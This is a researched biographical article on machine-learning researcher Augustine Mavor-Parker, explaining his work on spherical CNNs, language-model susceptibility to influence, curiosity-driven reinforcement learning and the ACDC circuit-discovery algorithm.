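# Augustine Mavor-Parker: research on curiosity, interpretability and reinforcement learning

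## Education, collaborators and early research

Augustine N. Mavor-Parker is a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of Vmax, a San Francisco company that builds training environments for AI agents. He earned his doctorate at University College London. His best-known research is ACDC, an algorithm he and four co-authors published in 2023 for finding the parts of a language model responsible for a given behaviour. Earlier, he worked on artificial curiosity and on neural networks for spherical images.

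A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and slightly adjusting each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the words "John took his hat and" in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), and the most likely continuations were "left" at 31% and "went" at 19%. Picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces whole passages.

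Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, making the actions that led to reward more likely. When rewards are rare, as in a maze with a single prize at the end, the agent has almost nothing to learn from. One way to address this is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself, for example when it encounters something it predicted badly. This encourages exploration even before the agent has found a prize.

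Training produces a working neural network but does not explain how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by identifying the internal computations that produce the network's behaviour.

### Career and collaborators

Mavor-Parker studied physics at UCL from 2015 to 2019. During his degree he applied machine learning to cosmology in autumn 2017, with a grant from the Royal Astronomical Society. In summer 2018 he interned at the DNA-sequencing company Illumina, where he worked on deep-learning methods for finding variants in DNA. He began a doctorate in reinforcement learning at UCL in September 2019. A month later he took a research job at CopernicAI, where he worked with the astrophysicist Jason McEwen until February 2021.

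From June to September 2022 he visited Oxford to work with Clare Lyle on generalisation in RL. In January and February 2023 he joined REMIX, a programme at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in Berkeley. Much of the work on ACDC took place there, according to *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024). That summer he was an intern with the neuroscientist Tony Zador at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, building RL agents that use language models to generalise. He finished the doctorate in June 2024 and co-founded an unnamed start-up in September. In March 2025 he became a founder fellow at South Park Commons, a community and fund for people starting companies. The entry for the unnamed start-up ends in June 2025, when the one for Vmax begins, so the two may be the same venture under different names.

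Nearly all of these dates come from Stackforce's *Augustine Mavor-Parker*, a recruiter's copy of his own career profile, whose running totals of months imply that it was made in about May 2026. Other documents confirm most of the places but few of the months. Standout, another recruitment site, lists the UCL doctorate, Redwood and Cold Spring Harbor without dates. In October 2024, Atkinson and Prakash described him as a UCL PhD student "now at a startup", which fits a start-up founded that September. His papers give UCL as his address in 2021 and 2023. Both papers on spherical data first appeared within the dates of the CopernicAI job, although they name a different company, Kagenova Limited of Guildford. The profile is the only source for the exact span of each degree, the months at Oxford and Cold Spring Harbor, and the June 2024 finish of his doctorate, for which no UCL thesis record has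 been found. It is also inconsistent about his present job, listing him as "CEO" at the top of the page and "Co-Founder, CTO" in the entry for Vmax.

Mavor-Parker worked repeatedly with two UCL academics during his doctoral years. Caswell Barry, a neuroscientist in the Department of Cell and Developmental Biology, studies how the brain represents space and memory. Lewis Griffin, in Computer Science, has worked on computer vision and, more recently, the psychology of language models. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), a paper on curiosity, lists Barry and Griffin as joint senior authors alongside Mavor-Parker and Kimberly A. Young, then of UCL and Boston University. Senior authors usually direct the research, but neither was necessarily his formal supervisor.

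### Neural networks for data on a sphere

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard networks for photographs, slide a small filter across a flat grid of pixels and apply the same weights at every position. A shape therefore produces the same response wherever it appears in the image. Other data, such as 360-degree video or a map of the whole sky, lies on a sphere. Flattening the sphere into a rectangle, as an atlas does, stretches shapes towards the poles, so a filter that fits a shape at the equator no longer fits it there. Placing the pixels on the sphere itself doesn't solve the problem either. Shifting a flat grid by one pixel moves each pixel to its neighbour's position, but a sphere has in general no perfectly regular arrangement of points, so the pixels don't line up with their old positions after a rotation.

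What a spherical network needs is rotational equivariance. Rotating the input and then applying a layer must give the same result as applying the layer and then rotating the output. For a layer A, a rotation R and any signal f,

A(Rf) = R(Af).

A classifier must also be invariant, meaning it gives the same label whatever the input's orientation. It can achieve this with equivariant layers by discarding everything that depends on orientation at the end.

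*Efficient Generalized Spherical CNNs* (Cobb, Wallis and colleagues, 2020), on which Mavor-Parker was third of seven authors, reduced the computation needed for strict equivariance. The method represents signals as sums of spherical harmonics, wave patterns that do for the sphere what sine waves do for sound. The bandlimit L, the number of degrees of these waves that the network keeps, sets the finest detail it can hold. Convolution is exact in this form, but every network also needs a non-linear step between convolutions. The usual choice, which replaces negative values with zero point by point, creates detail finer than L allows, and that detail reappears as error. On random signals, Cobb and colleagues measured a relative equivariance error of 0.34 for this step, against less than one part in a million for convolution.

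An existing, strictly equivariant method multiplies the harmonic components together in pairs. Its computation grows as C²L⁵, where C measures how much information a layer can carry, so doubling the resolution L takes 32 times the computation. Cobb and colleagues first split the components into separate channels and multiplied only within each channel, which reduced C² to C. Then they dropped most of the pairs. A layer that combines degree 1 with degree 2, and degree 2 with degree 3, already captures some of the relation between 1 and 3, so it need not combine those two directly. Keeping roughly enough pairs to link all the degrees (a minimum spanning tree) reduced L⁵ to L⁴, and a sparser selection reduced it to L³ log L. With a more efficient convolution as well, a layer with L = 64 and four channels needed 51 times fewer operations and 16 times less memory.

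Their clearest test used handwritten digits projected onto a sphere. A flat CNN classified 99.32% correctly when all the digits kept their usual position. When the researchers rotated only the test digits, its accuracy fell to 11.36%, about what guessing would give. The new network scored 99.34% on the same rotated digits. Training the flat network on rotated digits as well raised its accuracy to 90.74%, and the best earlier spherical network had already reached 99.08%. The accuracy gain was larger in chemistry, where the new network predicted molecules' energy with an error of 3.16, against 5.96 for the best earlier method in the comparison.

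Even computation that grows as L⁴ is too slow for large images. Strictly native spherical networks often could not handle more than thousands of pixels, while maps of the sky can have tens of millions. In *Scattering Networks on the Sphere for Scalable and Rotationally Equivariant Spherical CNNs*, McEwen, Wallis and Mavor-Parker (2021) put a fixed layer in front of the trained network. This scattering layer convolves the image with wavelets (localised ripples of different sizes), takes the absolute value, repeats the process, and then smooths the result. The absolute value is needed because a fine ripple swings above and below zero and would otherwise vanish in the smoothing. Its absolute value is never negative, so a coarse map can still record where the fine ripples are strong. The trained network can then run at low resolution. Since the wavelets need no training, the layer processes each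 image only once, before training starts, with computation that grows as L³.

McEwen and colleagues tried this on simulated maps of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The task was to distinguish maps whose fluctuations follow a Gaussian distribution from maps that depart from it slightly, a difference too faint to see. Accuracy was 53.1% without the scattering layer, barely above chance, and 95.3% with it. The network without the layer resembled one that the researchers had limited to coarse detail in their digit tests, so the gap measures how much fine detail the layer preserves. It doesn't show that the layer outperforms other high-resolution methods. In the digit tests, the layer raised accuracy on the smallest digits from 17.23% to 59.48% when they were rotated only at test time, a large improvement that was still poor accuracy for a classifier.

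The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted both papers, but the problem remained open. A later paper from McEwen's group, *Scalable and Equivariant Spherical CNNs by Discrete-Continuous (DISCO) Convolutions*, started from the premise that no existing framework was both scalable and rotationally equivariant, a less favorable assessment of the scattering approach than the scattering paper suggests. *Scaling Spherical CNNs* (2023), which cites the scattering paper, relied partly on code better suited to modern hardware and reported that its networks were competitive on several weather-forecasting tasks.

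### The study of influence on language models

In early 2023, around the time of the REMIX programme, Mavor-Parker also took part in a study from Griffin's group that tested whether a language model's answers shift under influence as people's do. If they did, psychologists could try out ideas about persuasion on a model first. He is the last of seven authors, but the order of names gives little indication of how much he contributed. The first version misspelt his name as "Marvor-Parker"; the version for a Toronto workshop that July, *Large Language Models respond to Influence like Humans* (2023), corrected it.

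The first experiment concerned the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable if they have met it before. Griffin and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in the UK and simulated 1,000 participants with GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements, then another 32, half of which had already appeared in the first round. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, covered truth, interest, sentiment and importance. GPT-3 keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, so the second prompt began with a recap of the earlier ratings. For each statement the researchers compared the average rating without earlier exposure, r, with the average after it, r′, and fitted

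r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5).

The offset is the boost at the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how the boost changes with how true the statement first seemed. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. Both tilts were negative, meaning that statements which already seemed true gained less. Neither people nor GPT-3 showed a comparable boost for interest, sentiment or importance, and the effect on truth disappeared in both if the first round had already asked about truth. That last match is the most persuasive part of the experiment, because a model that simply raised its ratings for any repeated sentence would still have shown the effect. People and GPT-3 differed on individual statements such as "Spiders have exactly six legs", which people gave an average truth rating of 2.0 and GPT-3 gave 6.0.

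The second experiment used simulated readers to repeat a study by Bos and colleagues of 7,286 people in 15 countries. Each person had read one of four versions of a news story about falling purchasing power. One was neutral, and the others blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Griffin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a half-completed survey with an invented person's age, politics and sense of deprivation, followed by the article, and had it fill in the remaining answers. They had simulated 2,153 readers when they reached their monthly query limit.

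Of 12 possible effects, three appeared in both people and GPT-3 with the same sign, two appeared only in people, three only in GPT-3, and four in neither. In both people and GPT-3, blaming immigrants made the story *less* persuasive, which Bos and colleagues had not expected. On a seven-point scale, the drop was 0.118 in people and 0.927 in GPT-3, nearly eight times as large. GPT-3 did not reproduce the finding that populist framing did more to move people to action if they felt deprived. The researchers acknowledged that they had run everything in English and had drawn each invented person's sense of deprivation independently of the other traits, either of which might explain some of the mismatches. They called the result mixed, which is a fairer description than the title of the workshop version.

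Griffin and colleagues considered three possible reasons why GPT-3 behaved this way: a mechanism inside the network, the meanings of the words, and mimicry of patterns that human persuasion has left in written text. Their experiments could not distinguish between them. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the general phenomenon has held up well enough that *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists priming and framing effects in language models as background knowledge.

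Griffin and colleagues were concerned that a model that responds to persuasion as people do could serve as a test audience for machine-written propaganda, with one system drafting messages and another testing them far faster than a human panel could. They judged that the harmful applications of such research outweighed the good ones, but they did not call for it to stop, because defenders against manipulation would need the same knowledge.

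## Curious agents and generalisation in reinforcement learning

If reaching the prize in a maze takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A curious agent can learn from its intrinsic reward in the meantime. In the usual design, a second network predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the size of its error becomes that reward. Predictions are good in places the agent has visited often, so it earns more by going somewhere new. Training then maximises

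r = rₑ + βrᵢ,

where rₑ is the reward from the environment, rᵢ is the intrinsic reward and β sets the balance between them.

### The noisy TV problem

If the maze contains a television showing random static, the network can never learn to predict the next frame. Its error stays high, so the agent gets more reward by watching the screen than by exploring. This is called the noisy TV problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and described this difficulty the same year.

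The error on a first visit to a room comes from epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can remove, while the error on static comes from aleatoric uncertainty, unpredictability in the world that remains however much data the agent collects. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), another attempt at the problem, starts from the same distinction. A good intrinsic reward would depend only on epistemic uncertainty, but the agent observes only the total error.

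Earlier methods tried to get around this in several ways. Inverse dynamics features (IDF) restrict the predictions to things the agent can affect. This works if the television plays by itself, but not if the agent holds the remote control. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the output of another, whose random weights never change, and uses the copying error as the reward instead of the error in predicting the future. The copying error falls for familiar observations, but every frame of static is new. A third method trains an ensemble of prediction networks and rewards the agent where they disagree. The networks should eventually all settle on the same average guess for static, but running several of them takes more computation.

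### Subtracting the expected noise

In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) used a single network that makes predictions and estimates how wrong they are likely to be. They call agents that use this method aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs). The paper is the published version of the curiosity work with Barry and Griffin.

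For each element of the next observation, such as the brightness of a pixel, the network outputs a prediction, μ, and a variance, v, which is an estimate of the prediction's squared error. Both depend on the current state and the action, so the network can learn that pressing the remote control makes the next frame unpredictable and that walking forward does not.

If the true value turns out to be s, the training loss for that element is

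L = (s − μ)²/v + λ log v.

Raising v reduces the penalty for a large error, while the second term stops the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. Mavor-Parker and colleagues took the loss from Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal's work on computer vision and added the weight λ. For an error that the network cannot reduce, the loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ, so a small λ produces large variance estimates.

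The intrinsic reward, added up over all the elements, is

rᵢ = (s − μ)² − ηv,

where η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract.

In an example with a single pixel, λ and η both equal 1. On a random screen the pixel is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the best prediction is 5 and the squared error is always 25. A predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 25, a variance of 25 gives about 4.2, and a variance of 100 gives about 4.9, so training settles on a variance of 25. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance, which is 25 − 25 = 0.

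In an unfamiliar room the same pixel is always 8, but the network predicts 4, so the squared error is 16. If the network predicts a variance of 1, as it might in familiar rooms, the reward is 16 − 1 = 15. Over several visits the prediction approaches 8 and the reward shrinks towards zero, which gives the agent a reason to move on. If the reward were plain prediction error, the agent would have received 25 at the screen and 16 in the room, and it would have stayed at the screen.

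### The link to acetylcholine

The idea of a separate signal for expected error came from neuroscience. Angela Yu and Peter Dayan had proposed that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals expected uncertainty, meaning how unreliable the brain expects its predictions to be. In their theory, more acetylcholine makes the brain rely less on its predictions and more on the senses, and another messenger, norepinephrine, signals unexpected uncertainty.

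Yu and Dayan left open whether acetylcholine tracks aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggested that it tracks aleatoric uncertainty, as v does in an AMA, and that norepinephrine tracks epistemic uncertainty. They designed an experiment to test the claim about acetylcholine. A rodent moves along a virtual corridor with two reward zones. Responding in the first zone sends it to a fixed place, and responding in the second sends it to a random place. If acetylcholine tracks aleatoric uncertainty, it should fall in the first zone as the animal learns but stay high in the second. If it tracks epistemic uncertainty, it should fall in both.

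The researchers reproduced these two patterns in a simple simulation and left the animal experiment to others. An agent that explores well with such a signal shows that the signal would be useful to a brain, but does not establish that brains have one. In the 2021 abstract, Mavor-Parker and colleagues presented AMAs as modelled on the brain's acetylcholine system. The published version gives the subject less emphasis, covering it in a short passage of the discussion and an appendix.

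### Tests in mazes and video games

The first test in the 2022 paper used pairs of handwritten digits and no agent. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on plain prediction error kept producing much larger rewards for the random pairs. The AMA network learned to predict high variance for the random pairs, and its rewards for the two kinds of pair became equal.

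The second test used MiniGrid, a set of simple mazes made of square tiles, with four or six rooms joined by doors. One otherwise useless action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. The researchers counted how many different states each agent visited. Without the noise, AMA and plain prediction error both explored more than an agent with no intrinsic reward. With the noise, plain prediction error and RND explored poorly, while AMA and the ensemble were almost unaffected. AMA's only advantage over the ensemble in this test was that it needed less computation, because the ensemble runs several networks.

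Super Mario and Space Invaders were harder because the network had to predict whole frames. The researchers added an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They trained the agents on intrinsic reward alone and used the game's own reward only to measure progress. Without the photographs, RND and IDF did better than AMA, which nearly matched plain prediction error on pixels. When the agents could call up photographs, AMA did better than every alternative, including the ensemble. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggested that RND and ensembles fail when the noise source contains a very large number of new images. In Mario they also tried frames of random pixels, and only AMA's performance didn't collapse. It still declined somewhat late in training, but so did that of other curiosity methods when the researchers ran them for longer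 without noise, probably because little of the game was left to learn.

The researchers had built the trap themselves in all these tests, but they found a natural one in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car around a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves or enters the maze, and the agent cannot predict when its dynamite will explode. An IDF agent learned to leave and re-enter the maze repeatedly while dropping dynamite. The 2021 version adds that this behaviour scored well because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. As the score rose, the share of the maze that the car covered fell sharply, so game score, the usual measure of exploration in such studies, would have wrongly suggested that the agent was exploring more.

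Subtracting the predicted variance from the IDF reward removed the trap. The pixel version of AMA gave less consistent results. Two of its five runs explored extremely well, two did well, and one stopped exploring. In that run, the agent found that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, so its games became very long. Most of the other methods also avoided the trap but didn't explore much.

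### When ignorance looks like noise

The method depends on v measuring only noise, and the loss doesn't guarantee that. When the error is large, training can lower the loss by improving the prediction or by raising the predicted variance, v. In the example above, if v rises to 16 in the unfamiliar room before the prediction improves, the reward is zero, even though none of the error comes from noise. With η = 2, the value used for Mario and Space Invaders, the reward would be −16, and the agent would learn to avoid a room it ought to explore.

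Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledged that their method isn't guaranteed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. They also warned that variance estimates become less reliable in the unfamiliar states that a curious agent is meant to seek out. They found that some randomness in the agent's actions offset misleading rewards. In MiniGrid they also limited the reward to between 0 and 1, which prevents a penalty for visiting an unfamiliar room but can't restore a reward that the subtraction has already removed.

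At the variance that minimises the loss, a purely random screen gives the agent a reward equal to its average squared prediction error multiplied by (1 − η/λ). With η = 2 and λ = 10, 80% of the reward for noise remains, so the agent behaves much like one using plain prediction error. In their tests on Mario, this weakly corrected agent reached a distance of 1,092 without the noisy TV and 451 with it. With λ = 1, the standard setting, the distances were 616 and 715. The stronger correction protected the agent from noise, but without the noisy TV the agent covered little more than half the distance that the weakly corrected agent did.

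That is what one would expect if v were absorbing ignorance, but the MiniGrid results showed the opposite pattern. With η = 1, agents in clean mazes explored more under the stronger correction, finding 100 new states at λ = 0.1 and 44 at λ = 10. In the main Mario comparison, AMA nearly matched plain prediction error when there was no noise, which also suggests a smaller loss than the settings test does.

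The clearer problem in MiniGrid is sensitivity to λ. When η and λ are both 1, noise should in theory cancel exactly, but the agent found 85 new states without the noisy TV and only 5 with it. The researchers attributed this to the sparse observations, which made the network less likely to predict high variance. Lowering λ to 0.1 raised the number found with the TV to 92. Anyone using the method in a new environment would have to find a suitable λ, and a value chosen without noise could fail badly when noise appears.

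### Rewarding learning progress instead

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) criticised AMA for needing too much data before it can filter out noise. Early in training v is still inaccurate, so the agent is still rewarded for random events. They proposed learning progress monitoring (LPM), which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions. Schmidhuber had suggested rewarding a fall in prediction error in 1991, as the first answer to the noisy TV problem, and LPM adds a practical way to measure that fall.

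LPM also uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation, and the agent updates it at regular intervals. The second learns, from a short record of recent errors, how large an error the first network would have made before its latest update. The reward is

rᵢ = expected log error before the update − log error now.

On the random screen, the squared error is 25 before the update and 25 after it, so the reward is zero from the start. If the error in the unfamiliar room falls from 16 to 4, the reward is log 16 − log 4, or about 1.4. LPM does not require an estimate of how much of an error is noise, but it gives little reward at first for a room that the network is slow to learn, even if there is much to discover there.

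Hou and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information the network has gained. They describe the reward as rising steadily with that gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish this.

In a direct comparison on the digit pairs, LPM's rewards for both random and predictable pairs fell to zero after about 150 training steps, against about 400 for AMA. Until AMA's rewards reached zero, it gave larger rewards for random pairs, so an agent would temporarily have favoured them. In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, LPM visited an average of 1,347.6 states across one clean and two noisy versions, 7.6% more than the next-best method.

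The most informative comparison for AMA used MountainCar, a small simulation of a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the share of bins each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
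| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| IDF | 90.9% | 12.8% |

AMA's 33% in the clean version was the lowest of the seven methods tested. With no noise to remove, subtracting a variance could only reduce the reward for useful exploration, so the result fits the weakness described above. It doesn't prove that the subtraction caused the low score, because AMA can also do badly when λ doesn't suit the environment. The comparison had no agent using plain prediction error on the same observations, which would have isolated the subtraction's effect. The noisy result is a more serious problem, because AMA is meant to resist noise.

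### Periodic activation functions

Mavor-Parker later worked with Matthew Sargent, Barry, Griffin and Clare Lyle on the critic, a network that many RL methods train to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. The critic's training targets depend partly on its own estimates for the next state, so its mistakes can feed back into its training. Critics usually contain ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Two groups had found that agents learned faster when the critic's first layer used a sine wave instead, but gave opposite explanations.

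Alexander Li and Deepak Pathak argued that the sine layers learned low frequencies, which make the critic's estimates change smoothly from one state to the next and so keep the critic from fitting errors in its targets. Yang and colleagues argued that the layers learned high frequencies, which let the critic capture fine detail quickly. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) investigated which was right in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*.

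A sine layer computes sin(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the weights and b an offset. Larger weights make the output oscillate faster as the input changes. The researchers defined a neuron's frequency as the number of full waves it passes through over a set of inputs:

f = (largest value of Wx − smallest value of Wx)/2π.

They trained both groups' designs on three tasks from DeepMind Control, a collection of simulated bodies that learn to walk, run or hop. Both designs ended at similar frequencies, far above where they began, unless the starting frequency was too high for the critic to learn well. The frequencies rose largely because weights generally tend to grow during RL training. This favours Yang and colleagues' account of what the layers learn.

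High frequencies made the sine critics sensitive to noise, because a small change in the input can move a fast wave from peak to trough. The researchers trained agents on clean observations and added random noise when testing them. At a moderate noise level, the sine critics did no better than ReLU critics and sometimes did worse. After 900,000 steps on a task where a four-legged body learns to run, the agent with a ReLU critic scored about 400 and the one with a sine critic about 250, although the sine version scored higher when the noise was low. Across eight tasks, the same noise shifted the sine layer's output by an average of 209 units, against 40 for ReLU.

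The team then tried weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also limits frequency. With it, the sine critics roughly matched ordinary ReLU critics under moderate noise on six of the eight tasks, and on two tasks they scored higher early in training. But weight decay also helped the ReLU critics, which then matched or beat the improved sine critics on every task. Because both kinds of network benefited, these results don't show that lower frequency alone caused the improvement. The tests also covered generalisation only to noisy observations in a familiar task, not to new tasks.

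## Automating the search for circuits in language models

By early 2023, researchers had explained only a few behaviours of small language models, mostly through slow experiments on one component at a time. Redwood Research started REMIX to see whether a larger group, planned at 30 to 50 participants, could do this work in parallel. Participants tested their explanations with causal scrubbing, a Redwood method that swaps a model's internal values in ways that shouldn't change its behaviour if the explanation is right. The method can show that an explanation is wrong but can't confirm that one is right, and someone still has to think of the explanation.

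Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated part of the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They wrote that causal scrubbing had inspired the work and that it would not have been possible without Redwood's support through REMIX. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper as a spotlight poster.

Arthur Conmy, the first of the five authors, was then an independent researcher and later joined Google DeepMind. Mavor-Parker, the second, and Aengus Lynch were doctoral students at UCL. Stefan Heimersheim was at Cambridge's Institute of Astronomy, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso was at the AI safety organisation FAR AI. Mavor-Parker's part in the work is unknown, because the paper has no contribution statement and the conference's author list doesn't mark equal or lead authorship. Conmy probably led the work,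 since the code is in his account, the acknowledgements thank three people for conversations with him that shaped ACDC, and the introduction to a series of video interviews, *Paper walkthrough automated circuit discovery with Arthur*, refers to the work as his.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

Modern language models are transformers, networks built in layers from two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between words, and blocks called MLPs process the information at each word. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so it can influence all of them. These connections between components are usually called edges. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, has about 32,000 edges when the three inputs of each head are counted separately. A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and edges that carries out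 one behaviour.

Conmy and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had found circuits in much the same way, and they described the process as a workflow with three steps:

1. **Choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric.** One much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". A common metric is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
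2. **Choose the units of the graph.** These can be whole attention heads, parts of heads, or the same head at each word separately. Smaller units show more but take longer to test. In one of their own experiments, the researchers did not separate the words, so they could not see that one head did two different jobs at different places in the text.
3. **Patch activations to find the units that matter.** The researcher runs the model on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, and records its internal values. Activation patching inserts one of these values into a run on the original sentence. If the output barely changes, that value carried little information about which name to choose.

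The corrupted sentence keeps the grammar, so patching doesn't pick out components that only detect that a name should come next. ACDC automates the third step, which researchers had been repeating by hand.

### How ACDC works

ACDC needs a measure of how far the output moves when it removes a connection. If the full model gives each possible next token x the probability P(x), and the reduced model gives it Q(x), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

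D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-token prediction.

ACDC starts with the whole graph and visits the components from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces the value on each incoming connection, one at a time, with the value from the corrupted input, and measures the KL divergence from the full model, averaged over the dataset. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, τ, ACDC removes the connection by keeping the corrupted value for the rest of the run. Otherwise it restores the original value.

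Suppose only two continuations are possible, the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and τ is 0.05. The output has three incoming connections, A, B and C.

| Connection tested | Already removed | Mary / John | KL divergence | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | none | 0.78 / 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.001 | remove |
| B | A | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.192 | keep |
| C | A | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.026 | 0.025 | remove |

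Only B remains, so ACDC moves to the component at the other end of B and tests its incoming connections in the same way. Components that could reach the output only through A or C drop out of the circuit. With τ = 0.02, ACDC would have kept C.

### Tests against hand-found circuits

The best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small is given the year a war began and the century it ended, and must complete the end date with a later year. Other researchers had already found a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections, all of them in that circuit. These covered all five of the circuit's component types but only about a quarter of its connections, which numbered 262 as Conmy and colleagues encoded it. On IOI, one run found nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the known circuit.

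The researchers adapted two earlier methods to compare with ACDC. Subnetwork probing (SP) uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off without harming the output. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) estimates each component's importance from the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the component's output changes.

Each method can return a larger or smaller circuit depending on its settings. The comparison therefore used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises how well a method distinguishes connections in the hand-found circuit from other connections across many settings. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In the third task, Docstring, a small model has to fill in the right variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

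| Task | Measure of change | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

ACDC was the best of the three methods on every task with KL divergence, but on only one with the task's own metric. The run that found the 68 connections used the task metric. With that metric, ACDC scored 0.461 overall across thresholds, which is worse than guessing, but a good threshold still gave a precise, partial circuit. Someone studying a new behaviour would have no hand-found circuit to use to judge which threshold was good.

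In another test, the researchers ran the methods on networks whose weights they had shuffled, so the networks could no longer perform the task. If a method still finds a working circuit in such a network, the circuit is probably spurious. HISP and SP had this problem to some extent, especially when they replaced values with zeros, and ACDC was less prone to it.

### What ACDC missed

Some attention heads in the IOI circuit make the right answer less likely. Removing one raises the logit difference, so ACDC did not find these heads at any threshold when it was set to maximise that metric. With KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 connections and included many heads that the earlier study had not documented.

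Redundant components are another problem. Suppose two heads send the values x and y to a component that computes

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y).

With x = y = 1, the output is 1. If ACDC sets x to 0, the output is still 1, so ACDC removes that connection. When it then sets y to 0 as well, the output falls to 0, so ACDC keeps the second connection. The resulting circuit shows only one of the network's two inputs, and which one depends on the order in which ACDC tests them. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer. Real models have a related kind of redundancy. Redwood Research reported that removing the main IOI circuit did surprisingly little harm, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate.

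The choice of replacement value also affected the results, and no option was best in every case. On Docstring, using zeros gave a larger circuit that matched the model much less well than one found with a corrupted input. The cleanest test used two small transformers that researchers had built from known programs, so their true circuits were known. On these, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros, but corrupted inputs gave AUCs of only 0.679 and 0.200 with the task metric.

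The hand-found circuits were a less reliable standard. On the Docstring task, the full model gave the correct variable name a logit 0.48 higher on average than the wrong ones. The hand-found circuit of 37 connections gave the correct name a logit 1.6 lower, so on its own it tended to choose wrongly. The original researchers had proposed those connections without software to test them. ACDC found a circuit of 98 connections that gave the correct name a logit 0.32 higher, much closer to the full model, but an overlap score would have counted most of the extra connections as errors.

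ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run of the model for each connection it tests. The number of connections grows with the square of the number of components, according to a correction in the notes for Conmy's interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The simplest IOI run took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip, but some larger ones took several hours. According to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), ACDC could not handle more than a few hundred examples, or models with billions of parameters.

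Atkinson and Prakash reviewed ACDC in 2024 and judged its results relatively poor, though they relied on figures that included a bad score for Docstring that does not appear in the table above. Atkinson thought ACDC's main value was the idea that researchers can automate the search for circuits and score the algorithms against known examples. Later work supports that view, since most of it keeps the task and replaces the algorithm.

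### Attribution patching

The first replacement came within months and had Conmy as a co-author. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Conmy estimated the effect of every connection at once instead of testing each in turn. If a connection carries the value e, and L is the metric, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e.

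The first factor is how far the value would move, and the second, the gradient, is how fast the metric changes as the value starts to move. Two forward runs of the model supply the values, and one backward run supplies all the gradients, however many connections there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks the connections by this estimate and keeps the top ones. HISP scores whole components in nearly the same way.

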